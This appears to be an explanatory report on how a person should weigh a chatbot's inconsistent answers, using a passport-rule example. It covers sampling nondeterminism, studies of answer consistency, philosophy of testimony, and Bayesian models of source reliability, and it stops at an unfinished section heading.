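# How a rational person should weigh advice from an inconsistent AI

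## What does it mean for an AI advisor to be inconsistent?

An AI advisor is inconsistent when its answers to one question, or to several related ones, cannot all be true. The advisor is usually a chatbot built on a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. Suppose a traveller asks such a chatbot whether the country she is about to visit requires a passport with six months' validity. She asks in ten separate conversations, using the same words each time. The chatbot answers yes eight times and no twice.

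Both answers are plausible, because countries differ on this. According to the UK government's *Entry requirements* for Vanuatu, a British passport must have at least six months left on the day of arrival. Under its *Entry requirements* for Barbados, the passport only has to cover the planned stay. Mistakes about entry rules can also disrupt travel. The OECD's *ChatGPT visa error strands Australian author at airport* (2025) reports that Mark Pollard missed a conference after relying on ChatGPT's answer that he needed no visa. NDTV's *ChatGPT's Wrong Advice Leaves Influencer Couple Stranded At Airport* reports that airline staff kept a Spanish couple off a flight to Puerto Rico because they lacked a travel authorisation that ChatGPT hadn't mentioned.

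The traveller's ten answers raise three questions. How much should the two "no" answers lower her confidence in the "yes" and in the chatbot? Can ordinary users detect inconsistency when they usually see one answer per conversation? And should the chatbot disclose its inconsistency, for instance by reporting the eight-to-two split with its answer?

### Why one model gives different answers

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems vary from run to run, take the process step by step. The model computes a raw score $z_i$ for every token that could come next. A formula then turns the scores into probabilities:

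$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, a setting that makes the probabilities more even when it is high and concentrates them on the top-scoring candidates when it is low. In the tutorial's toy example, four candidates have scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. The leading candidate's probability rises to 87% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 45% at 2. The software then samples a token, which means drawing one at random according to these probabilities. It adds the token to the text and starts again.

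Now suppose the model has an 80% probability of answering yes to the traveller's question and a 20% probability of answering no. Her ten conversations are ten draws. Eight yeses is the most likely result, but it has only a 30% chance. There is an 11% chance that all ten answers are yes, in which case she would see no inconsistency even though the model is the same. If the model writes out some reasoning first, the draw that determines its answer may come long before the yes or no, because each sampled token becomes part of the input for the next one.

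Setting the temperature to zero doesn't quite end this in practice, even though the software then always takes the token with the highest score. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, Horace He gave one model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

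The differences came from arithmetic. Computers round numbers as they add, so the order of addition matters. With $10^{20}$ standing in for any very large number, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes out as 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ comes out as 0.1. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. When He replaced the routines responsible, all 1,000 texts were identical. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) adds that these tiny differences change the output when the top two scores are nearly equal, so a model will mostly be unaffected when one score is clearly the highest.

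The remaining causes change the model's input or the model itself. The input can change because of different wording, an earlier exchange in the same conversation, or a stored memory of a previous one. If the chatbot searches the web, it may retrieve a government page on Monday and an old forum thread on Tuesday. Companies also update their models, sometimes between one question and the next. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the random draws doesn't prevent any of these changes. The traveller can't tell from her ten answers alone which cause produced the two noes, but a no based on a rule published yesterday deserves more attention than one produced by an unlucky draw.

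### Kinds of inconsistency

It helps to sort cases by what changed between the conflicting answers.

| Kind | What changed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat inconsistency | Nothing the user typed | The identical question gets a yes in one conversation and a no in another |
| Rewording inconsistency | The phrasing | "Is six months' validity compulsory?" gets a yes, "Must my passport have six months left?" a no |
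| Reversal under challenge | The user objected or expressed doubt | A yes becomes a no after "Are you sure?" |
| Incoherence | The question | The chatbot answers that every visitor needs six months, and also that a visitor with three months left may enter |
| Contradiction within one response | Nothing, since there is only one answer | A reply opens with "Yes, six months" and ends by stating that validity for the stay is enough |

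The traveller's case is an example of repeat inconsistency, which current models show less of than older ones did on questions of advice. *Can Large Language Models Provide Security & Privacy Advice?* (Chen, Arunasalam and Celik, 2023) put common misconceptions about computer security to two chatbots five times each. ChatGPT took the same stance every time on 70.5% of them, and Google's Bard did so on 85.2%. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2026) put 270 security questions from real users to newer models ten times each. It counted GPT-5.5 as consistent on 97% of the questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 94% and Claude Opus 4.7 on 92%.

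Those percentages need some care. Kim and colleagues compared the ten answers in pairs, used a second model to score how far each pair supported each other, and called a question consistent if the average score exceeded 0.5. Ten answers make 45 pairs. With eight yeses and two noes, 29 of the 45 pairs agree. If agreeing pairs scored 1 and conflicting pairs 0, the average would be 0.64, and the traveller's question would pass as consistent. So a figure of 97% leaves room for a good many stray noes. (The commercial models also had web search switched on, so some of the variation that did show up may come from search results.)

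The amount of variation depends a lot on the model. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2025) asked small open models the same multiple-choice questions ten times and typically found consistent answers on only 50% to 80% of them. Factors other than size also matter. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) had models answer surveys ten times in the role of particular respondents. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.97 or higher on both survey measures, while GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on one and 0.77 on the other.

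Consistency also depends on the task. In *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly read the same 1,000 customer comments and list the main themes. They scored the difference between two lists from 0 (every theme matched) to 1 (none did), counting different names for the same theme as a match. The average was 0.77. A strong model that answers yes-or-no questions consistently can still be very inconsistent when it has to choose what to include in a list.

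Consistency does not measure correctness. In Kim and colleagues' tests, Llama 4 was the most consistent model, at 97.4%, but it also gave the worst advice, with good answers on only 47% of the questions. A model can make a self-consistent error, a wrong answer that it gives repeatedly, and *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) gives the same warning about models whose exam scores barely changed between runs.

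The best evidence on rewording inconsistency comes from Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*. They paraphrased factual and mathematical questions, removed paraphrases whose meaning had changed, and ran 13 models with sampling turned off. Average accuracy usually moved by no more than five percentage points, but the answers to up to 23% of questions switched between right and not right when the wording changed, with gains and losses largely cancelling out. The newest models they tested, GPT-4.1 and the Qwen 3 family, date from April 2025 and are old by now, so the 23% is a poor guide to the size of the problem today. Human checkers also rejected between 2% and 8% of the paraphrase pairs as not quite the same question, which would account for some of the switches. The finding that average accuracy can stay steady while individual answers change doesn't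 depend on either number.

Experiments on reversal under challenge use very simple prompts. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025) followed a model's answer with "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong", none of which contains any information about the question. A further experiment added a paraphrase of the original question to each prompt, which is closer to how people talk but mixes two kinds of inconsistency.

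Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper urging developers to train models for consistency, offer a way to see what the kinds of inconsistency have in common. When two questions are related, their answers should be related in a corresponding way. If the questions mean the same thing, the answers should too, even when the user has revealed which answer they would like. If the questions concern claims that rule each other out, the model should not affirm both. For example, a model that has learned that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan (the history is only illustrative) should reject the statement that the Meiji era fell in Japan's feudal period. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) documents a simpler inconsistency, in which a model's answers give different dates for the same event. Pres and colleagues stress that each answer may look fine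 when read alone, and that the conflict appears only when someone compares them.

Unlike other kinds of inconsistency, a contradiction within one response can be spotted by reading that response alone. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of errors in language models, gives the example of a reply that starts as a description of Joe Biden's record in office and then attributes to him a tariff policy from Donald Trump's term. Chen, Arunasalam and Celik found a few replies that first agreed with a misconception and then refuted it.

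### When variation is harmless

Most differences between two answers don't matter. Feynman was born in Queens, which is part of New York City, so all 1,000 of those texts had his birthplace right. Two answers can also make the same main point but differ in which supporting details they give, or how many. A contradiction in the main answer is more serious because at least one of the two answers must be false.

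Kim and colleagues found both contradictions and compatible differences among answers that had scored at least 9 out of 10 for quality. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 whether HTTPS, the protocol behind the padlock in a browser, makes a website safe. One answer was that it guarantees both encryption and a check on the site's domain, which contradicts another answer that it guarantees only encryption. When they asked Gemini 3.1 Pro for the recommended file permissions on a Linux computer, two answers gave the same defaults, but one added stricter settings for private data. Those answers are compatible, but a user who saw only the one without the stricter settings might leave private files exposed. A missing detail also caused the trouble for the couple bound for Puerto Rico. So it is worth asking of any two answers whether both could be true and whether a person would do the same thing after reading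 either.

Sometimes an AI advisor gives conflicting answers because the question leaves out a fact that the answer depends on. MIT's *Must my passport be valid for 6 months into the future* tells international students that US regulations require a passport to be valid for six months beyond the planned stay, but that agreements with some countries exempt their citizens. A traveller who doesn't mention her nationality could get both a yes and a no, each correct for some nationalities. (MIT adds that there has been inconsistency over whether the rule covers every entry or only the first, so the problem isn't limited to AI.) From here on, this report assumes that the traveller's question names her nationality, the country and the date, so that exactly one of yes and no is right.

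### Testimony, credence and Bayes' rule

Someone gives testimony when they state that something is true and a hearer takes the statement as a reason to believe it. Most people know their date of birth only from testimony. Philosophers disagree about whether a chatbot's output counts as testimony, but the arithmetic of weighing a report is the same whether it comes from a friend, a thermometer or a chatbot.

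The arithmetic needs three quantities. A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. Source reliability is the probability that a source's report on a given kind of question is correct. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a report is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising credences in the light of evidence, is simplest when it uses odds:

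$$\text{new odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

Suppose the traveller starts with no idea whether the rule exists, so her credence is 0.5 and her odds are 1 to 1. Suppose also that the chatbot is right about entry rules 80% of the time, whether the true answer is yes or no. She asks once and gets a yes. The probability of a yes is 0.8 if the rule exists and 0.2 if it doesn't, so the likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Her odds become 4 to 1, which is a credence of 4/5, or 0.8.

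Her credence equals the chatbot's reliability only because she started at even odds. If a good guidebook had already persuaded her that there was probably no such rule, so that she started at odds of 1 to 9, the same yes would have raised them to 4 to 9, a credence of about 0.31.

The phrase "whichever answer happens to be true" also matters. Suppose a chatbot answered yes for every country. If 80% of countries had the rule, it would be right 80% of the time, but it would be just as likely to say yes where the rule was absent as where it was present. The likelihood ratio would be 1, and a traveller who already knew how common the rule was would learn nothing from asking.

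The 80% in this calculation is the chatbot's reliability, which is easy to confuse with its eight yeses out of ten. Those yeses give its agreement rate, the share of repeated answers that match the most common one. The traveller can measure that at home by asking one question many times. To measure reliability, she would have to ask many different questions and check the answers, for example against a list of the actual entry rules. A chatbot could have an agreement rate of 100% on her question and be wrong all ten times.

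## Is a chatbot's answer testimony, and does inconsistency cancel the right to trust it?

The traveller's calculation used a given figure for the chatbot's reliability. In practice, she has to find that figure or trust the chatbot without it. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about whether a hearer may trust a speaker without knowing how reliable the speaker is, and their answers affect what she loses when the chatbot contradicts itself.

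### Reductionism and anti-reductionism

Reductionists hold that a hearer needs evidence of reliability before she may believe what she hears. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* states the view as two conditions. She must have positive reasons, not themselves based on testimony, to think the testimony reliable. She must also have no undefeated defeater, where a defeater is information that removes or weakens the justification for a belief. The view goes back to David Hume, who argued in *Of Miracles* that people trust witnesses only because experience has shown them that reports usually match the facts. Experience has also shown them that witnesses mostly remember well, are inclined to tell the truth and feel shame when caught in a falsehood.

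A global reductionist wants evidence that testimony in general is reliable, which is hard to collect without relying on testimony. Someone who checks Alice's reports by asking Bill then has to check Bill. Elizabeth Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, agreed that this project looks hopeless and defended a local version, which requires only evidence that this speaker is trustworthy about this utterance. Fricker first defined a speaker as trustworthy about a claim if the claim would be true were the speaker to assert it on this occasion. A weaker definition, requiring only that the speaker doesn't in fact assert something false, is inadequate because a hearer who already knew the claim was true would then know that the speaker was trustworthy about it, even if the speaker had guessed. The hearer needs evidence about the speaker, and a record of the speaker's statements that she has confirmed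 for herself is good evidence.

Anti-reductionists such as Thomas Reid in the eighteenth century and C. A. J. Coady and Tyler Burge in the twentieth hold that a hearer may, by default, believe what she is told. She doesn't need evidence that the speaker is reliable, as long as she has no unanswered reason for doubt (an "undefeated defeater"). *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony* (Graham 2016) discusses Burge's version, the Acceptance Principle, which entitles a person to accept anything that she understands and that is presented as true, unless she has stronger reasons not to.

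The main argument for this view is that reductionism sets too high a standard. A three-year-old can't have checked her parents' track record, and a visitor who asks a stranger for directions to her hotel knows almost nothing about him, yet both seem justified in believing what they're told. The main argument against the view is that it permits gullibility. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey imagines aliens dropping a notebook, apparently in English, which reports that tigers have eaten some of their friends. A reader has no particular reason to doubt the notebook, but it would be odd to believe it. A first-time chatbot user is arguably closer to the notebook's reader than to the visitor, since she sees fluent English but has little idea how it was produced.

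### What a contradiction takes away

Both schools treat contradiction as a warning, as did earlier writers. In the late seventeenth century, John Locke listed six things to consider in testimony: the number of witnesses, their integrity, their skill, the author's purpose if the testimony comes from a book, the consistency of the account's parts and circumstances, and contrary testimonies. Hume's similar list starts with contradiction between witnesses, then adds witnesses who are few or of doubtful character, who have an interest in what they affirm, or who speak with hesitation or too much vehemence. Locke separates inconsistency within an account from conflict between accounts, but when a chatbot contradicts itself, it isn't obvious which of the two has happened.

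For a reductionist, the traveller's two noes count against the chatbot's track record. Normally she would have to check its answers against another source, such as a government page, to build that record. But trusting the page means relying on more testimony, and a strict reductionist will ask what supports that. She can count a contradiction against the chatbot without another source. Exactly one of yes and no is right, so either two or eight of her ten answers are wrong. She therefore knows, without looking up the rule, that the chatbot has been right at most eight times out of ten on her question.

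Fricker's definition of trustworthiness applies to one utterance at a time, so it allows for a source that is trustworthy on eight of the ten occasions and not on the other two. With a human adviser, she may be able to tell the bad occasions from the good because he was tired, in a hurry, or talking about last year's rules. Sampled answers often give her no such clue, and the noes may come in the same helpful tone as the yeses.

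Hume advised setting the opposing cases against each other and subtracting the smaller number from the greater. He wrote that a hundred cases against fifty leave a doubtful expectation, while a hundred against one leave a fairly strong one. But in Hume's cases, someone has seen how things turned out. The traveller has ten unchecked reports, so subtracting two from eight measures how consistent the chatbot is, not how reliable it is.

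For an anti-reductionist, the noes defeat the traveller's default entitlement to believe the yes, or at least badly damage it. Each no is a reason to think the yes is false (a rebutting defeater), and the disagreement is a reason to think the chatbot is a poor guide to the question, whichever answer is correct (an undercutting defeater). Burge's principle lets the entitlement survive weaker reasons for doubt, and one stray no in a hundred conversations might be weak enough. Working out how far a given contradiction should lower her credence requires a formal model of the source, which neither school's principle supplies.

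Another user who asks the same chatbot once and gets a yes has met no contradiction, so he seems to keep his right to believe the answer while the more careful traveller loses hers. This is partly because she has learned something he hasn't, but whether he keeps that right also depends on what he ought to know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* distinguish psychological defeaters, which are doubts a hearer has, from normative defeaters, which are doubts she ought to have given her evidence. A user who has often seen chatbots change their answers ought to have some doubt about a single yes, even if none crosses his mind. The doubt can be small if the model seldom varies on that kind of question.

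So inconsistency can cancel the traveller's right to trust the chatbot by default, but she can still be justified in believing it if she has evidence, which the reductionist thought she needed from the start. If she finds that the chatbot has an excellent record on entry rules, or that both of its "no" answers came from an out-of-date web page, she may be justified in believing the "yes" again. A contradiction about passports also gives her little reason to distrust the chatbot on recipes, because a record on one kind of report is only weak evidence about another.

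### Testimony, assertion or instrument reading

If a chatbot's output isn't testimony, the principle that gives us a default right to trust testimony doesn't apply to it, so there is no such right for inconsistency to cancel.

According to Graham, Burge's argument for default trust starts from the idea that an intelligible assertion is a sign of a rational source. A chatbot produces intelligible text after training on text, and people disagree about whether that makes it a rational source, so the argument leaves the chatbot's case open. Graham thinks the argument falls short even for human speakers. If people's statements are mostly true because of contingent facts about human social life, it is unclear how default trust would apply to a machine that takes no part in that life.

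Álvarez and Espinosa (2024), in *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios*, argue that a chatbot's statement has the same value as any other instrument's output, such as a tsunami alert. They draw on Bernard Williams, who argued in 1973 that a machine can't be insincere. A person can say something she doesn't believe without malfunctioning, but a machine whose output doesn't match its inner state has broken down. Repeat inconsistency fits this account poorly. If the chatbot is an instrument, it has noise built in, so nothing has broken when sampling gives the traveller a no.

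A related view is that chatbots lack the commitment that an assertion needs. Álvarez and Espinosa take this from the philosophers Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn, who hold that a system can assert something only if it is open to sanction. Listeners must keep track of its credibility, the system must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for it. Current chatbots can meet the first two requirements, they argue, but not the last. A chatbot's loss of credibility may hurt the company behind it but not the chatbot itself, which is a modern version of Hume's point about shame.

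The same conditions allow for machine assertion, since a system that had something to lose might meet them. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller already use the term "quasi-testimony" for machine output that resembles testimony and conforms to a similar norm, such as a boarding announcement from an airport loudspeaker. Álvarez and Espinosa object that a recorded announcement can be traced to people who are responsible for it, whereas nobody can predict exactly what a language model will produce. In the traveller's case, nobody at the company decided that the chatbot should tell her no in her seventh conversation.

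A chatbot that answers the traveller's question with yes and then no has given at least one false answer, whether we treat its answers as assertions or as instrument readings. If they are assertions, the chatbot also owes the traveller a retraction of one of them, but if they are readings, nobody has broken a rule.

Bell's master's thesis in philosophy, *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), recommends reasoning about an AI as if it were a human testifier, except where a difference between the two bears on the question. This can be done without first settling whether a chatbot's answer is testimony. Both humans and AIs can have a track record, but only humans can be sincere or be fit targets for resentment. A human witness who changes his story has probably said something false, and he may also be lying. A chatbot that contradicts itself has probably said something false too,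 but the suspicion of lying doesn't carry over, because it depends on sincerity. Neither does the usual next step of asking what the speaker stood to gain.

### Magnus: the usual checks fail

Suppose the traveller accepts that she needs evidence. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) describes five ways people decide whether to believe a claim they find online and argues that chatbots undermine all of them.

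One way to judge a claim is to rely on the source's authority, but in Magnus's view a chatbot can't be an authority on anything, because it has a model of what people write and not of the world they write about. Another is to notice whether the text reads like an expert's. This is some evidence when a person wrote it, because someone who picks up the language of physics usually picks up some physics too, but a chatbot can have the language without the knowledge. A third is to ask whether the claim is plausible. That still helps to rule out absurd answers, but it can't do much to support sensible ones, because a chatbot's guesses can be worded as confidently as its reports.

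A fourth way is to test the source on things one already knows. Magnus did this with ChatGPT in 2023. It described quite well the argument from inductive risk, a much-discussed topic in the philosophy of science. When he then asked about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a related idea that appears in only a handful of papers, it attributed the thesis in one exchange to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Anyone who trusted ChatGPT because of its first answer would have been misled about the lesser-known topic, where they needed help.

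The last method is to compare several sources. Magnus thinks that asking one chatbot several times is little better than asking once, and that someone who will also consult traditional sources has no reason to consult the chatbot. Adapting a rule from the sociologist Harry Collins, Magnus concludes that people shouldn't trust a chatbot unless they have a reason they can explain clearly, which amounts to reductionism applied to machines.

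The best reply is that such reasons are now easier to find. Magnus doubts that a reliability figure would mean much, since it would vary with the model, the topic and the wording, and companies keep changing their models. But Kim and colleagues' grades for security advice show that researchers can produce such a figure for a named model and a given kind of question, though it will go out of date, as a restaurant guide does. Magnus's main example also comes from ChatGPT 3.5. If a chatbot searches the web and links to the government page, the traveller has a reason to consult the chatbot, because it found the page.

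Magnus allows that implausibility counts against an answer even though plausibility doesn't count for it. Similarly, conflict between repeated answers could count against them even if agreement doesn't count for them. Ten matching answers may be little better evidence than one, depending on how far they share their errors, but if two answers conflict, at least one is false. Asking again can therefore be a useful way to find errors, even if Magnus is right that it can't certify an answer.

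### Pritchard: reliable but not trustworthy

Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, accepts that chatbots are mostly right, which Magnus doubts, but argues that they still don't deserve trust. Pritchard distinguishes trusting people from trusting objects. A person who lets you down has betrayed you, whereas a parachute that fails has only disappointed your expectations. Pritchard holds that trusting a person's word requires at least that she believes what she tells you. A creationist who teaches evolution accurately because her job demands it fails this test, and her pupils might feel betrayed if they found out. In Pritchard's view, a chatbot can't be trusted in this way either, because it doesn't understand what it produces and so can't believe it.

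The remaining kind of trust is the kind we place in parachutes, which Pritchard says requires safety. An outcome is safe if it couldn't easily have failed to happen, so even a very probable outcome can be unsafe. If a parachute opens 99% of the time but a design flaw makes it nearly fail on every jump, nobody should trust it, even though it is reliable. Knowledge also requires safety. Someone who concludes from the odds alone that her lottery ticket has lost doesn't know that it has, because a few balls could easily have fallen differently. She would know if she read the result in a good newspaper. Pritchard argues that chatbots give accurate answers by default but have no concern for accuracy, so they can easily produce a false one. As evidence, Pritchard cites the sources they invent and how readily they withdraw a false statement when a user challenges it.

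Repeat inconsistency seems better evidence for this than anything Pritchard mentions. A chatbot may withdraw a true statement under challenge as well as a false one, so its readiness to back down is hard to interpret. The traveller's case is simpler because, even if yes is correct, she would have got the opposite answer to the same words in one conversation out of five, on average. If she had asked once and believed the yes, she would have been right partly by luck.

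But not every answer is fragile. When one answer has nearly all the probability, another draw would almost certainly have produced it again. It would be more accurate to say that only some chatbot answers are fragile, which is a weaker claim than Pritchard's title. Pritchard could respond that a user who sees one answer can't tell which sort it is, and that a stable answer may be consistently wrong. Both points are fair, but they show that the user needs more information, and many of the answers could still be safe.

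A more basic reply is that a person deciding what to do needs a credence, whether or not her belief is safe enough to count as knowledge. A lottery ticket might have one chance in ten million of winning, and even a careful newspaper could misprint a result more often than that. If so, someone who concludes from the odds that her ticket lost has better grounds for confidence than someone who reads the result in the newspaper, though on Pritchard's account only the reader knows. To decide whether to renew her passport before she flies, the traveller needs the probability that the rule exists and a sense of how bad a mistake would be. (The faulty parachute is alarming partly because a near-failure on every jump is a reason to doubt the 99%.) Pritchard's practical advice is consistent with this. A person can gain knowledge with a chatbot's help by combining its answer with independent support,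 so the traveller who gets a yes and then checks the government page can know that the rule exists.

### Who is speaking when conversations disagree?

The ten conversations could count as one witness who changed his story, as ten witnesses who disagree, or as one instrument with noisy readings.

The changing witness is the most misleading picture, though also the most natural, because all ten answers come under one name. A man who tells the police on Tuesday that he was at home and on Wednesday that he was at the cinema normally remembers what he said on Tuesday, which makes the change suspicious. Unless the chatbot stores memories between conversations, it produces each answer without access to the others, so the no in the seventh conversation isn't a change of mind about the yes in the sixth.

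The ten answers are more like repeated readings from a noisy instrument than the testimony of ten witnesses. Eight witnesses against two would make a strong case for yes if they had formed their views separately. But all ten answers come from the same training data and learned weights, so if the model has learned something false about the country's rules, the error can appear in every conversation. Similarly, a bathroom scale can give slightly different readings each time and also be two kilos out on all of them, and repeated weighing would reveal only the variation.

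The picture the traveller chooses matters for her credence only through what it implies about how common errors are and whether they come together. Suppose a consular clerk rolls a ten-sided die on every call, reads out the correct rule on a roll of 1 to 8, and states the opposite on 9 or 10. Suppose also that a chatbot gives right and wrong answers in the same proportions, and just as independently. The same run of yeses and noes from either one should give the traveller the same credence about her passport. She would have much more right to be indignant at the clerk than at the chatbot, though she could be annoyed at the company that sells the chatbot, and perhaps at herself.

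Some philosophers would say the choice also affects justification. On the assurance view, a speaker who tells you something personally guarantees that it is true, and this guarantee helps justify your belief even though it isn't evidence. If a chatbot can't give guarantees, its answers lack that support. But the traveller's evidence about how often the chatbot is right stays the same, and so does the credence which that evidence supports.

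Hume's remark about shame bears on credence because it concerns what a source will do next. A clerk whose supervisor confronts him with two opposite answers has a reason to stop rolling the die. Pointing out the contradiction to a chatbot may change the rest of that conversation, but a new conversation usually starts with no record of it, so the traveller has no reason to expect her eleventh answer to be more careful than the first ten.

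## How much should a single contradiction lower confidence?

Suppose the traveller asks the passport question only twice, in separate conversations, and gets a yes and then a no. The two answers normally cancel, so her credence returns to where it was before she asked. She should also trust the chatbot less, but how much less depends on how well she knew its record and how she expects an unreliable source to behave.

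The earlier calculation fixed the chatbot's reliability at 80%, so no answer could change it. For a contradiction to lower her trust in the chatbot, she has to be unsure about both the rule and the chatbot's reliability, and revise both opinions at once. In *Formal models of source reliability*, Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020) compare the two main models of this kind, Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann's from 2003 and Erik Olsson's from 2011. They illustrate the basic idea with a woman who reads an acquaintance's claim that vaccines cause autism. She thinks the claim is false, so she should trust the acquaintance less, but she should also become slightly less sure that it is false.

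People seem to reason in roughly this way without being taught. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, gave participants short claims from named sources, such as a clinical nurse specialist recommending valium for a severe cough. Participants raised or lowered their trust in a source depending on how expected its claim was, and their belief in the claim depending on how reliable the source seemed.

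### A source that is either perfect or random

In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a reliable source is always right. An unreliable one is a randomizer, whose answers have no connection with the truth. Four conditional probabilities define the model. Each is the probability of a yes:

| | The rule exists | The rule does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot is reliable | 1 | 0 |
| The chatbot is unreliable | $a$ | $a$ |

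The number $a$ is the randomization parameter, and a value of 0.5 makes the unreliable chatbot a fair coin. Let the traveller start with a credence of 0.5 that the rule exists and a 0.8 chance that the chatbot is reliable. Then

$$P(\text{yes} \mid \text{rule}) = 0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.9$$

$$P(\text{yes} \mid \text{no rule}) = 0.8 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$$

The likelihood ratio is 9, so the first yes raises her credence from 0.5 to 0.9. This is higher than the 0.8 in the earlier calculation because here even an unreliable chatbot is right half the time by luck. The chance that the chatbot is reliable stays at 0.8 because, at her starting credence of 0.5, a perfect chatbot was as likely to say yes as a random one. If the randomizer leaned towards yes, say with $a = 0.9$, the same answer would raise her credence only to 0.84 and would lower the chance that the chatbot is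 reliable to 0.69.

The chatbot then answers no. A perfect chatbot can't give both answers, so this one must be random. The probability of a yes followed by a no is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05 whether or not the rule exists, so her credence goes back to 0.5. The chance that the chatbot is reliable falls to 0, and it would do so even if she had started out 99.9% sure that the chatbot was reliable. Any further answers would be worthless to her, since she now knows that they are random.

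That is a harsh conclusion to draw from one stray answer. Merdes and colleagues defend the model as the minimum a hearer can assume about a stranger, rather than a description of how real sources work. It works quite well for a single report. With two reports, though, the all-or-nothing assumption alone determines the result. That assumption is also plainly false of a language model that gives one answer with 80% probability and the other with 20%.

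### Reliability as a spread of values

Olsson's model lets a source's reliability take any value from 0 to 1. At 1 the source is always right, at 0.5 it is no better than a coin flip, and at 0 it is always wrong, which makes it as informative as a perfect source once the hearer knows this. Collins and colleagues give the example of a used-car dealer whose praise for one of two cars is a reason to prefer the other. The hearer doesn't know the source's reliability, $x$, so she spreads her credence over the possible values.

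Her starting spread here is a Beta(4, 1) distribution, with density $4x^3$. Its mean is 0.8, most of its probability lies close to 1, and it gives about a 6% chance that the chatbot is wrong more often than right.

The first yes raises her credence to 0.8, the mean reliability. For the yes and the no together, the probabilities at any given $x$ are

$$P(\text{yes, no} \mid \text{rule}) = x(1-x), \qquad P(\text{yes, no} \mid \text{no rule}) = (1-x)x$$

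These are equal whatever $x$ is, so her credence returns to 0.5. To update her view of the chatbot, she multiplies the starting density by $x(1-x)$. The result is proportional to $x^4(1-x)$, so her new distribution is Beta(5, 2), with a mean of 5/7, or about 0.71.

A Beta(4, 1) distribution behaves like a tally of four right answers and one wrong one. Exactly one of the chatbot's two answers is right, so she can add one to each side of the tally without knowing which one it is.

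The size of the drop therefore depends on how much evidence the 0.8 was based on. If she had started with Beta(40, 10), which has the same mean but carries the weight of fifty answers, the contradiction would lower the chatbot's mean reliability only from 0.8 to 41/52, or about 0.79. Her credence about the passport would still go back to 0.5, because a good record doesn't favor either of the contradictory answers over the other.

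Olsson's own rule works step by step and gives a slightly different figure. After each answer the hearer updates her credence and her spread, then treats the two as unrelated when the next answer arrives. The yes leaves the traveller with a credence of 0.8 and the same Beta(4, 1) spread. A chatbot of reliability $x$ would now give a no with probability $0.2x + 0.8(1-x)$, which is $0.8 - 0.6x$. Under the spread, the average of $x$ is 0.8 and the average of $x^2$ is 2/3, so the new mean reliability is

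$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.8 - 0.6 \times \tfrac{2}{3}}{0.8 - 0.6 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.24}{0.32} = 0.75$$

The step-by-step rule ignores the link between the chatbot's reliability and whether its first answer was correct. After the yes, the chatbot has one more success if the rule it was asked about exists (a mean reliability of 5/6) and one more failure if it doesn't (a mean of 2/3). Someone who accounts for this link expects the second answer to contradict the first with a probability of about 0.27. Under the step-by-step rule the probability is 0.32, so the contradiction is less surprising and lowers confidence in the chatbot less.

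| | At the start | After the yes | After the no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect or random: credence in the rule | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Perfect or random: chance the chatbot is reliable | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Graded: credence in the rule | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Graded: mean reliability, both answers together | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.71 |
| Graded: mean reliability, step by step | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.75 |

The shortcut also makes the order of the answers matter. Under the step-by-step rule, the traveller who started with a credence of 0.1 from her guidebook ends at 0.15 if she hears a yes and then a no, but at 0.12 if she hears a no and then a yes. Updating on both answers together leaves her at 0.1 in either order. Merdes and colleagues regard joint updating as the correct Bayesian method, but they doubt that people can do it in practice, because it requires remembering every report and redoing the calculation each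 time, though this is little work when there are only two answers about a passport.

### Why the models agree about the passport and disagree about the chatbot

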